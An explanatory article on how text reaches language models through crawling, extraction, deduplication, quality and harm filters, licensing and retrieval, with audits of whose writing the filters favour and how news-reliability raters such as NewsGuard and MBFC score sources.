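# Whose reliability? Curated licensed corpora and the viewpoints language models inherit

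## How text reaches a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, called the corpus, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers draw on the corpus and on documents that the surrounding software looks up when a user asks a question.

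Developers discard much of the web, usually with software that scores pages for "quality", and some also pay publishers for archives or for permission to show articles in answers. Developers do both partly to improve accuracy.

Text passes through several stages between a published page and a language model's answer. Suppose a regional newspaper reports that the tap water in its town is contaminated. The report quotes three residents and blames the water company.

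### From the page to the corpus

A crawler first has to find the report. Crawlers are programs that visit web pages, save them and follow their links to other pages. A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away by using robots.txt, a plain text file on its site that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should leave alone. The file works only if whoever runs the crawler chooses to obey it. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company designed its training crawler, GPTBot, to respect these instructions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, gives a similar assurance for ClaudeBot but adds the words "where appropriate".

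Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In late 2023 it held around 250 billion pages and was growing by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) explains that the crawl spread out from a list of addresses first crowdsourced in 2008, and that crawls of this kind favour wikis, news sites and blogs and lean heavily towards English. The archive is therefore not a random sample of the web, and an English-language newspaper is more likely to be included than most sites.

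The archive also keeps its old snapshots, so a newspaper that turned crawlers away in 2024 is still there as it stood in 2019. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied such opt-outs retroactively to the training data for Apertus, a Swiss model with a fully public recipe. They took the million English-language domains and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text, fetched the robots.txt files that still existed in January 2025, and deleted any text those files now blocked, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones (a token is a word or part of a word). Where they found no file, they kept the text. Their rule goes by domain, so if another site has copied or rewritten the water report, the newspaper's robots.txt doesn't affect the copy.

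A saved web page is mostly menus, advertisements and code. Extraction pulls out the article, but it can lose information. *CORTEX* (2026) found that Resiliparse, a widely used extraction tool, does not reliably keep a page's publication date, and added a second tool to recover it. Without its date, a warning about this week's water reads like a permanent fact about the town. *AICC: Parse HTML Finer, Make Models Better* (2025) ran two extraction methods over the same crawl and put both results through identical filters, so that any difference between the resulting models had to come from extraction. It concluded that finer parsing produces better models.

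The next step is deduplication. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies from twelve years of Common Crawl, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Many of the copies were presumably the same page captured in successive snapshots. Exact matching compares a fingerprint computed from each document, and changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so it misses a syndicated version of the water report with a new headline. Developers therefore often add a fuzzy method that compares overlapping runs of words, as *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) did, which should catch the syndicated version. A thorough paraphrase will probably get past both methods, and one newsroom's reporting then appears in the corpus several times under several names, where it looks like independent confirmation.

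Next, some filters drop pages in the wrong language or from blocklisted sites, while others target abusive text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, but exempted collections that a stricter filter had already narrowed. This kind of filter may remove a court report because it quotes racist threats. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that selects documents for the corpus, often by their similarity to text that somebody has already marked as good.

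The documents that remain get a weight in the mixture. Albalak and colleagues describe all selection of this kind with two functions. A utility function *v*(*x*) gives document *x* a score, such as the probability that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection rule φ turns that score into the whole number of times *x* appears in the training data. A value of 0 excludes the document, 1 includes it once, and higher values repeat it. Filtering is the case where φ can only be 0 or 1.

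The weights can also change during training. For the larger Apertus model, all the ordinary English web text in the first five trillion tokens came from a collection that a classifier had selected as educational, roughly a third of its parent collection. For the next stage, Hernández-Cano and colleagues narrowed that third to about a tenth and added text that a different classifier had chosen. They later switched to another educational collection, and added Wikipedia only at the end. Program code was in the mixture from the start, but for the last stage they selected it by score and included the highest-scoring files twice. Depending on how educational it looked, the water report could have been included for the first third of the run and then dropped, without any check on whether the water was contaminated.

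### From the corpus to the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole mixture. A 1,200-token report makes up less than one part in ten billion of a 15-trillion-token run like that of Apertus. One report will hardly change how a model writes about water companies in general, though it might be the only text that names the town's reservoir. General habits come from masses of similar documents, so rules that admit or drop millions of documents matter more than a decision about any one of them.

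Pretraining does not store articles for later lookup, though models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding about 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens from the training signal. They report that verbatim recall stayed low even for passages that appeared 128 times in training, while performance on other tasks held up. A model may therefore have learned from an article even if it cannot recite it.

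Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using example answers and judgements about which of several answers is better. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes human reviewers who rate responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The water report itself seldom appears at this stage, but the raters' preferences may well affect whether an answer about the town names a culprit or says only that "residents have raised concerns". The raters can be few or unusual. Ziems and colleagues cite a Peking University preference dataset that relied on 28 annotators, and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project where 89% of the contributors identified as male and the median age was 26.

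### Two routes into an answer

The report can also reach the model through retrieval, which means fetching documents when someone asks a question. The software searches an index or the live web, picks a few pages, and places their text in the model's input next to the question. The model then writes an answer from that material and can cite it. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. If the newspaper has corrected the story since the model was trained, a new fetch brings in the corrected version, while the weights may still reflect the old one.

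Retrieval may be the only way for a model to draw on text about recent events. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and a European release in November 2025. Unless Google updated the model later, it could use a report from summer 2025 only by retrieving it.

Publishers' controls do not correspond exactly to the two routes. Google offers publishers a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended. Google says it governs both the training of Gemini models and "grounding", its term for retrieval, in the Gemini apps. The setting does not cover all of Google's AI. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs* recounts testimony by Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, the division that trains Gemini. He said opt-outs had removed 80 billion tokens from DeepMind's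 training data, but Google's search team could still use the same publishers' text for its own AI. A newspaper missing from Gemini's training data could therefore still be used in the AI answers on Google's results page.

Evidence about what a model learned in training does not settle what it gets from retrieval, or the reverse. A test with search switched off measures what is in the weights. Counting the links under an answer measures retrieval only partly, because a linked article may supply only some of the answer. For example, an answer may cite a newspaper for a lead level but take its view of who is to blame from older stories in the training data. If live access to a publisher's articles makes answers more accurate, training on its archive would not necessarily do the same.

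Outsiders can count citations, but finding out what text a model was trained on is much harder. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognized text from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, the publisher that the second author founded. The researchers showed each model a paragraph alongside three machine-made paraphrases, in all 24 possible orders, and recorded how often it picked the original. They then compared books from before the model's training cutoff with books from after it, measuring the chance that an older book outscored a newer one. A result of 0.5 means no sign of recognition. GPT-4o, now an old model, reached 0.82 on paywalled text, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.96. The smaller GPT-4o Mini, with the same cutoff, reached 0.56.

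That is suggestive, but each score is based on only 24 books and the interval is wide. Even a more precise score wouldn't show how the text reached the model. Rosenblat and colleagues mention several possible sources, including a pirate library that held all the books, an older dataset of books, and snippets scattered around the web. The same uncertainty applies to the water report, since a model that knows about the contamination may have learned about it from the newspaper or from someone who rewrote the newspaper's story.

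### Three kinds of selected corpus

The terms "curated" and "high-quality" cover at least three kinds of data, each selected by a different party.

Filtered web text is the part of a web crawl that passes a quality filter. The filter's designer decides what to keep, and publishers usually have no say beyond robots.txt. Licensed text comes from a publisher under a paid contract, and the publisher and the model developer agree on what it covers. The contract may grant a training licence, which is permission to train a model on the text, or a display licence, which is permission to retrieve, summarise or quote it in answers. The third kind is text in the public domain or under an open licence. The law determines what is in the public domain, either because copyright has expired or because it never applied, while authors choose whether to grant an open licence, which lets everyone reuse their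 work. This third kind includes many old novels but mostly excludes recent newspapers.

The three kinds of source are easy to confuse. Common Crawl's terms of use let anyone use the archive free of charge, as *CORTEX* notes, but Common Crawl does not own the pages in it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe their data as openly available, but for most of the web text this means only that the publishers had not objected, not that they had given permission. They also used openly licensed program code and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, though they included the books to study memorisation, inserting passages a controlled number of times, from one to 128. Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts" among its sources, which fits none of the three kinds well, because owning a copy of a book is different from holding a licence to it.

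One article can also belong to two kinds at once. The water report may pass a filter as a web page and also appear in an archive that the newspaper's owner has sold. The difference matters for research because anyone with enough computing power can rebuild a filtered corpus from Common Crawl and test what the filter did, which nobody outside the contract can do with a licensed archive.

### What developers disclose

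A few projects publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a main mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, followed by 100 billion tokens of the project's best text and practice tasks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the scripts that rebuild their corpus.

The companies with the most users disclose far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found training data among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, which may explain some of the fall, but most firms scored in both years lost points, and some stopped disclosing certain information.

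The EU's AI Act has since required developers to disclose somewhat more, by publishing a summary of the content they trained on. The duty began in August 2025, but as the law firm Slaughter and May notes, the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form, which is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline" and requires less detail about licensed data than about some other sources.

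The completed forms contain little detail. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl, while Google names no public dataset. OpenAI and Anthropic also both put their text at more than ten trillion tokens, the highest option on the form, but neither gives the share from any source. On the question about commercial licences, Anthropic answers yes but names no licensor. OpenAI ticks "Other" and explains that its partnerships may include rights to display content and access to non-public material such as archives, so it is unclear how much of the licensed text was used in training.

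News is hard to find in any of the three documents. OpenAI's list of the most relevant sites it crawled ranges from patent repositories to "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's list includes technical documentation, reference works and mathematics, and Google's includes education, government, law and research. Newspapers may be included under "general-interest", or they may be a small part of the whole, but the summaries are not detailed enough to tell.

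The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these documents. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in August, the lab complained that no provider had named the websites it crawled, and that most cited Common Crawl without the version, so nobody could look up which pages were in it. By early December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models for which the lab could find none. The lab gave Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+.

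The newspaper in the example therefore has little chance of learning whether its report went into any of the big commercial models, or by what route. With Apertus, it could at least see the reasons for the selection. Hernández-Cano and colleagues settled on their final educational collection because it gave the largest performance gain in trial runs on a small model. That is a sensible way to choose, but it also determined how much local news the model would learn from, and whose, without anyone having to think about local news. Filters, licences and retrieval all raise the same questions about who decides which text is reliable and what else that choice brings in.

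## Quality: what the filters measure

Albalak and colleagues describe a quality filter as two functions, one that scores each document and one that selects documents based on their scores. The score mostly measures how closely a text resembles examples the filter's designer chose, rather than how good the text is, and designers have chosen very different examples.

The crudest filters use hand-written rules instead of examples. The rules for C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and dropped pages containing a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of program code. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a newer web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, tested several of C4's rules separately. The punctuation rule raised a small model's score on a common-sense benchmark more than any other rule, but removed about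 30% of the text.

Other filters use a classifier. The designer collects a set of good examples, takes random web pages as a contrast, and trains a program to tell the two apart. If both sets are the same size and the classifier is ideal, the score of a document *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) / (*r*(*x*) + *c*(*x*))

where *r*(*x*) is how common text like *x* is among the good examples and *c*(*x*) is how common it is in the crawl. A score of 0.9 means that this kind of text is nine times as common in the chosen set as on the web at large. Truth does not enter into the formula, and a designer who starts from other examples will get another score for the same page.

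Hand-written rules measure something else. *Dolma* (2024), on another open corpus, scored web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia and put about 22% in the top group and half in the bottom one. The researchers were surprised that their rule-based filters left those proportions unchanged.

### The GPT-3 filter, step by step

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is old, but researchers have studied it more closely than any later one. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a classifier trained to distinguish good examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. The good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The classifier used word counts and ignored word order, so it gave "the council blamed the company" and "the company blamed the council" the same score.

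The selection rule involves chance. For each document the software draws a random number from a Pareto distribution with exponent 9, and keeps the document if the number is larger than 1 − *s*. The details of the distribution matter here. The random-number function in the formula comes from NumPy, a software library, and its version of the Pareto distribution starts at 0. The textbook version starts at 1, which would have let practically every page through. With NumPy's version, the chance that a draw exceeds some number *t* is (1 + *t*)^−9. Putting 1 − *s* in place of *t* gives the chance of keeping a document:

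P(keep) = (2 − *s*)^−9

A page with a score of 0.9 has a 42% chance of being included in the corpus. At 0.5 the chance is 2.6%, and at 0.1 it is 0.3%. About one in 512 pages that score zero is also included, because the designers wanted the corpus to contain some text unlike their examples. If the report on contaminated tap water scored 0.5, it would be about one-sixteenth as likely to be included as a page that scored 0.9.

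Filtering reduced OpenAI's text from Common Crawl from 45 terabytes, compressed, to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI also included the good examples in the training mixture and repeated them. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text.

The exponent sets how strict the rule is. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus, combined the same rule with its own classifier. An exponent of 9 would have kept 6% of documents, while 3 kept 24%. The corpus's builders chose 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed, a practical reason unrelated to the line between good and bad writing.

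### Newer designs

DCLM, a public testbed for comparing data recipes, appeared in 2024 and starts from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. Its filter is again a simple classifier, but its examples of good text are a collection of instructions with mostly machine-written answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A page therefore scores high if it reads like a helpful reply. The filter keeps the top-scoring tenth, so whether a page is kept depends on the rest of the pool. If the next crawl contains more spam, the water report moves up the ranking even if its text stays the same.

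FineWeb-Edu, a selection from the FineWeb corpus, started from a written instruction instead of a set of good examples. Its builders asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

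Rating the whole web this way would be too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), which needed school-grade labels for a similar purpose, estimated that labelling just the finished FineWeb-Edu collection would cost about $46 million. FineWeb's builders instead trained a much smaller model to imitate 410,000 of Llama's ratings and used the other 50,000 to check it. The small model's agreement with Llama, rather than with teachers, was 82% on F1, a measure that balances missed pages against wrongly included ones.

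Keeping pages rated 3 or higher leaves 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Lowering the threshold to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, about four times as many, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). What a 3 means also depends on which model's ratings were used to train the classifier. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared classifiers trained on the ratings of different models. Those based on Google's Gemma gave higher scores than those based on Mistral, which gave higher scores than those based on Llama. All ranked documents in much the same order, with rank correlations above 0.87. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but models that learned from similar text might well share a notion of what counts as educational.

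*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier, trained only on English, did not transfer to Portuguese, and describes a new one built with a translated prompt. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reused the prompt for German but added separate scores for coherence and information value. A coherent, informative report about one town's water supply might still get a low score as teaching material.

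FineWeb-Edu is still in use, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on it. FineWeb-Edu's builders checked how the filter changed the mix of topics. They found that it increased the share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics, and reduced the share on business, finance and law and on entertainment and travel.

They also trained one small model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, and compared how well the two predicted other kinds of text, using perplexity, where a lower number means a better fit. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu lowered perplexity on research papers from one archive from 32 to 23. It raised perplexity from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on the matching set of tweets labelled "white". The model trained on lesson-like pages was unsurprisingly worse at predicting tweets, but the gap between the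 two groups also widened, with perplexity on the African American English tweets going from 2.5 to 3 times that on the "white" tweets. Perplexity also rose on a group of misogynist forums, where few people would object to a worse fit.

### Accuracy, prizes and postcodes

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether the GPT-3 score matches other ideas of quality. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using openly available text in place of the original examples of good text. Their version distinguished reference text from ordinary web text with 92% accuracy.

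To test for factual accuracy, they scored some 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.085). With that many articles, a large difference would almost certainly have shown up, so the score is close to useless for separating these two groups of outlets. The test does not show whether the score can separate true articles from false ones, because the ratings apply to outlets rather than single articles, and unreliable outlets also print plenty of true stories. But a classifier built on word counts has no obvious way to do so.

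The score did little better on student essays, with a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' marks across 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The score depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products look better than they are scored 67 points higher on a 100-point scale than essays on the baseline question. A question about travelling in groups, which invited personal stories, produced some of the lowest scores. Scores for Pulitzer Prize-winning books varied by genre, and the winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

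The best-known part of the study examines whose writing scores well. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they could match to census data by postcode. In 10,000 opinion pieces, subject and style had large effects on the score. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

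They then averaged the scores for each school and ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each local characteristic with the others held constant. A one-point higher score was associated with a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the county's population, a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree, a doubling of house prices, or a quadrupling of the number of pupils. Public schools scored 1.5 points above private ones, which privilege alone does not explain.

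Each effect is small, but they add up. If one school is in an entirely rural county and another is in an entirely urban one, and the urban school's neighbourhood also has a graduate share 50 points higher and house prices eight times as high, the regression predicts a difference of about 13 points between their scores. Under GPT-3's selection rule, lowering an article's score from 0.40 to 0.27 roughly halves its chance of inclusion, from 1.5% to 0.7%.

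Together, these local characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. The rest was quite possibly due to the subjects students chose. The schools were also not a random sample, since all of them used the same website template. Wealth, education and city life do go with higher scores, but subject and style are a much better description of what the classifier responds to.

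### Occupations, topics and regions

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question from school newspapers to 10.3 million websites, each with a page where the owners describe themselves. They extracted occupations, interests and countries from those pages, then ran ten filters over another page from each site. Five scored how closely the page resembled a reference text, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit. One applied hand-written rules from Gopher, a DeepMind model. The other four were language detectors, which developers use to keep only English.

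Lucy and colleagues simulated two cut-offs for the scoring filters. The first removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and the second kept only the highest-scoring tenth. If a filter affected all groups equally, the first would remove about 10% of each group's pages and the second would keep about 10%. With the GPT-3 recipe, the first cut-off removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. The second kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents and 37% of those by game developers. When the reference was Wikipedia alone, the second cut-off kept a third of the pages by sopranos.

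The occupations a filter scores highly mostly depend on the topics it scores highly, which in turn depend on its reference set. Every classifier whose examples included pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia scored news and media sites highly, placing 27% to 32% of them in the top tenth. The reference set does not fully determine the topic scores, however. Two filters that both used Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other a perplexity score, had only weakly correlated topic scores (0.38).

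The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of those from law sites. Many of the fashion pages were lists of products and had probably relied on pictures. The same rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. The gaps were wider for the language detectors, one of which was 2.4 times as likely to remove an Eastern Asian page as a Northern European one. Some of those pages mixed English with Chinese or another language, while others only contained foreign names. Asian pages still had the lowest detector scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

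Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, with their editors and budgets, to do better than individuals, but Gopher's rules removed 28% of organisations' pages and 26% of individuals'. The scoring filters rated pages by people in less prestigious jobs slightly lower, while a country's wealth made no significant difference. A home inspector's page is often just an advertisement, and a corpus probably doesn't need many of those. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so a real pipeline, which applies several in a row, could have a larger or smaller effect.

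### Word lists and harm filters

Filters for offensive text work in the same part of the pipeline, and the oldest kind is a list of forbidden words, which cannot distinguish pornography from sex education. C4's builders dropped every page containing any word from a list of mostly sexual terms. This cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The discarded pages were therefore about three times as long on average as those kept, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

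*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited that word list and three other filters: the Hatebase list of slurs, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma project, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while it is in use. The test sentences were in English, came from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, and mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

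| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Central American mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

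Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only over the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 76.8% is therefore the share of flagged sentences with transgender mentions that the word list flagged, not the share of all transgender mentions that it would remove. The other three filters flagged transgender mentions at about the same rate as cisgender ones, or slightly less often.

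All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, but this may partly reflect the make-up of the pool, since the word list supplied most of its transgender sentences and two of the guardrails tend to agree with the word list. The 99% rate for Central American mentions could come from a batch of near-identical adult advertisements rather than from writing about Central America in general.

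Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for normal use. The panel was also very small, and the two students agreed only moderately after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.46).

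Analyzing individual sentences also leaves out how the filters treat whole pages. A word list that drops a page for one word does more damage than a sentence count shows. A classifier that scores the whole page might do less, since one suspicious sentence among fifty harmless ones can have little effect on the score.

The filters in the school-newspaper study and in *AboutMe* come from models and corpora of about 2019 to 2023, and the 2026 audit covers harm filters. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifiers on writing by people of known background. Such a test would not be hard, since both classifiers are public and the builders of another filter based on a language model's ratings have already run theirs on the *AboutMe* websites. Outsiders cannot run such a test on the filters behind GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini because the companies have not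 released them.

### The case for filtering

No developer can train on everything. DCLM's pool of 240 trillion tokens is sixteen times what Apertus was trained on, and a random sample would be full of cookie notices, spam and pornography. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable, but they object that developers rarely explain their criteria.

Filtering also improves the benchmark scores that developers use to choose filters. In a comparison of two small models trained on equal amounts of text, FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Training on FineWeb-Edu also took much less computing, since a model needed only 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took 300 billion with the next best open corpus.

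It is less clear how widely those gains apply. A filter that selects lesson-like pages ought to help with exam questions, and FineWeb's builders say that tests closer to how people use language models might be a better guide. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both discard about 90% of their data, which leaves too little for very long training runs. Gururangan and colleagues cite *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) for the finding that aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at some tasks. Whether filtering still helps the largest models is a separate question about accuracy.

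### Lost speakers and lost viewpoints

When filters exclude a group's writing, critics often conclude that the group's views are missing too, but that conclusion needs its own evidence. A viewpoint here can be a stance (a position for or against something) or a framing (the choice of which facts, causes and words to put forward).

Suppose a filter removes every blog post by residents of the town with bad water but keeps a city newspaper's article that quotes them and blames the company. The corpus still contains the residents' stance, though perhaps without the details that only a resident would think to mention. Now suppose the filter keeps pages by writers from every region and occupation, but all of them have copied the company's press release. An audit of who wrote the pages would not reveal that the corpus contains only one side of the dispute.

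The audits provide the strongest evidence on topics. Filters clearly change what a corpus is about, and a model trained on less text about a subject may give less information about it. The evidence on speakers is fair, with modest effects for wealth and prestige and larger ones for certain occupations and for English from Asia. There is very little evidence on stance. Articles about Trump scored high in the school newspapers, but this result doesn't show whether articles supporting him scored higher than those opposing him. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties had higher average scores, but those counties also tend to be more urban and better educated, and a county's vote is weak evidence of the views in a student's article.

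To show a loss of viewpoints, researchers would also have to label the stances and framings in a pool of text before and after filtering, then train one model on each version and compare the models' answers. Gururangan and colleagues chose not to train any model on the students' articles, for privacy reasons. FineWeb's builders did train matched models, but tested them on exams and on how well they predicted various kinds of text, not on opinions.

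Stranisci and colleagues come closest to the subject. Their two readers wanted to keep 54 of the 500 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint. One of those sentences accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as future voters. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. A model could therefore have learned that view in training, and a guardrail could still have kept it out of the answer.

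## Reliability: who certifies a source, and for what

The GPT-3 filter gave nearly the same scores to news outlets that fact-checkers trusted and to outlets they distrusted, so a developer who wants accurate text needs another way to pick sources. The obvious one is to use professional ratings of news sites, but how much these help depends on what the raters measure.

### A truth rate for a kind of question

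Reliability is the rate at which a source's claims on a given kind of question are true. For a source *S* and a kind of question *K*,

*R*(*S*, *K*) = (true claims by *S* about *K*) / (all claims by *S* about *K*)

The idea goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman was mainly thinking of processes such as perception and memory, but the same test applies to the habit of believing a particular newspaper.

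The kind of question matters because few sources are equally good at everything. Suppose the newspaper that reported the contaminated tap water gets 99 of every 100 football results right, but only 7 of every 10 claims about chemistry. An average over all its claims would mostly reflect how much football it prints. Someone also has to decide what counts as the source. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected to Goldman in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that the process behind any one belief fits many descriptions, each of which can have its own success rate. The newspaper, its science desk and the reporter who wrote the water story may well have three different rates.

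People often judge a source's reliability by some other property. A well-written press release can be false. Authority is the power to settle a matter officially, so a health ministry's declaration that the water is safe has legal effects even if the laboratory mixed up the samples. Popularity can also mislead people. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that its non-expert annotators marked about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, probably because the outlets were popular. Independence concerns who can tell an editor what to print, and an independent newspaper can still be careless. A licence makes the use of an article lawful, whether or not the article is true.

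A source can also mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose the water company truthfully states in a public notice that it tested 40 homes in March, that lead was within the legal limit in all of them, and that it has since replaced the pipes at the primary school. The company leaves out that it tested only homes built after the ban on lead pipes, and that nobody has tested the school's water since the work. Most readers will conclude that the town's water is safe, although the company never claimed this and the tests do not support it.

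By the definition above, the notice is perfectly reliable. Goldman's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) has a separate standard, power, that identifies part of the problem. A process has power if it correctly answers many of the questions people want answered, and the notice answers none about older homes. Its framing also creates a false impression, which a truth rate can't detect.

Measuring reliability directly requires knowing which claims are true, and a reader who knew that would hardly need the source. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what those who certify experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their past records. Goldman thought the past record might be the best evidence, because some expert claims become easy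 for anyone to check later, such as a prediction that an eclipse will happen on a certain day. Commercial raters act as the certifiers in this scheme, and their methods combine past record with other signs.

### What the raters count

NewsGuard is an American company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

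| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No significant level of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clear labelling of advertising | 7.5 |
| Disclosure of who is in charge | 5 |
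| Information about the writers | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60 out of 100. A careful newsletter would lose 17.5 points if its owner, editor and writers were anonymous for fear of reprisals. It would lose another 12.5 if it had published no correction in the past year, perhaps because it had nothing to correct, and 12.5 more if it mixed reporting with comment. It would then score 57.5 without having printed a falsehood. A site that fails the two heaviest criteria and passes the rest gets exactly 60, "Credible with Exceptions", although a site that publishes false stories would often lose the points for corrections too. Real sites may seldom look like either of these, but the arithmetic shows how much the score can differ from the share of a site's stories that are true. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses the scores to study misinformation on social media,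 also notes that they measure a source's credibility under NewsGuard's rubric, not the accuracy of individual articles.

NewsGuard does consider omission. Its definition of egregiously misleading content covers failing to mention extensive evidence that overwhelmingly contradicts a claim. The water company's notice would probably pass, because nobody carried out the tests that would have produced the missing evidence.

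Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website founded by Dave Van Zandt, rates more than 9,000 sources and is popular with researchers. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), failed fact checks make up 40% of its factual-reporting rating, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. Failed fact checks are a kind of track record, but fact-checkers do not pick claims at random, so an outlet they watch closely will collect more failed checks than an equally careless one they ignore. Coverage is also limited, since MBFC had rated only about a fifth of the domains in that study's search results. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) criticises MBFC's methodology page as thin until 2025, when the site introduced detailed rubrics. Studies that used older ratings therefore relied on judgements whose basis is hard to reconstruct.

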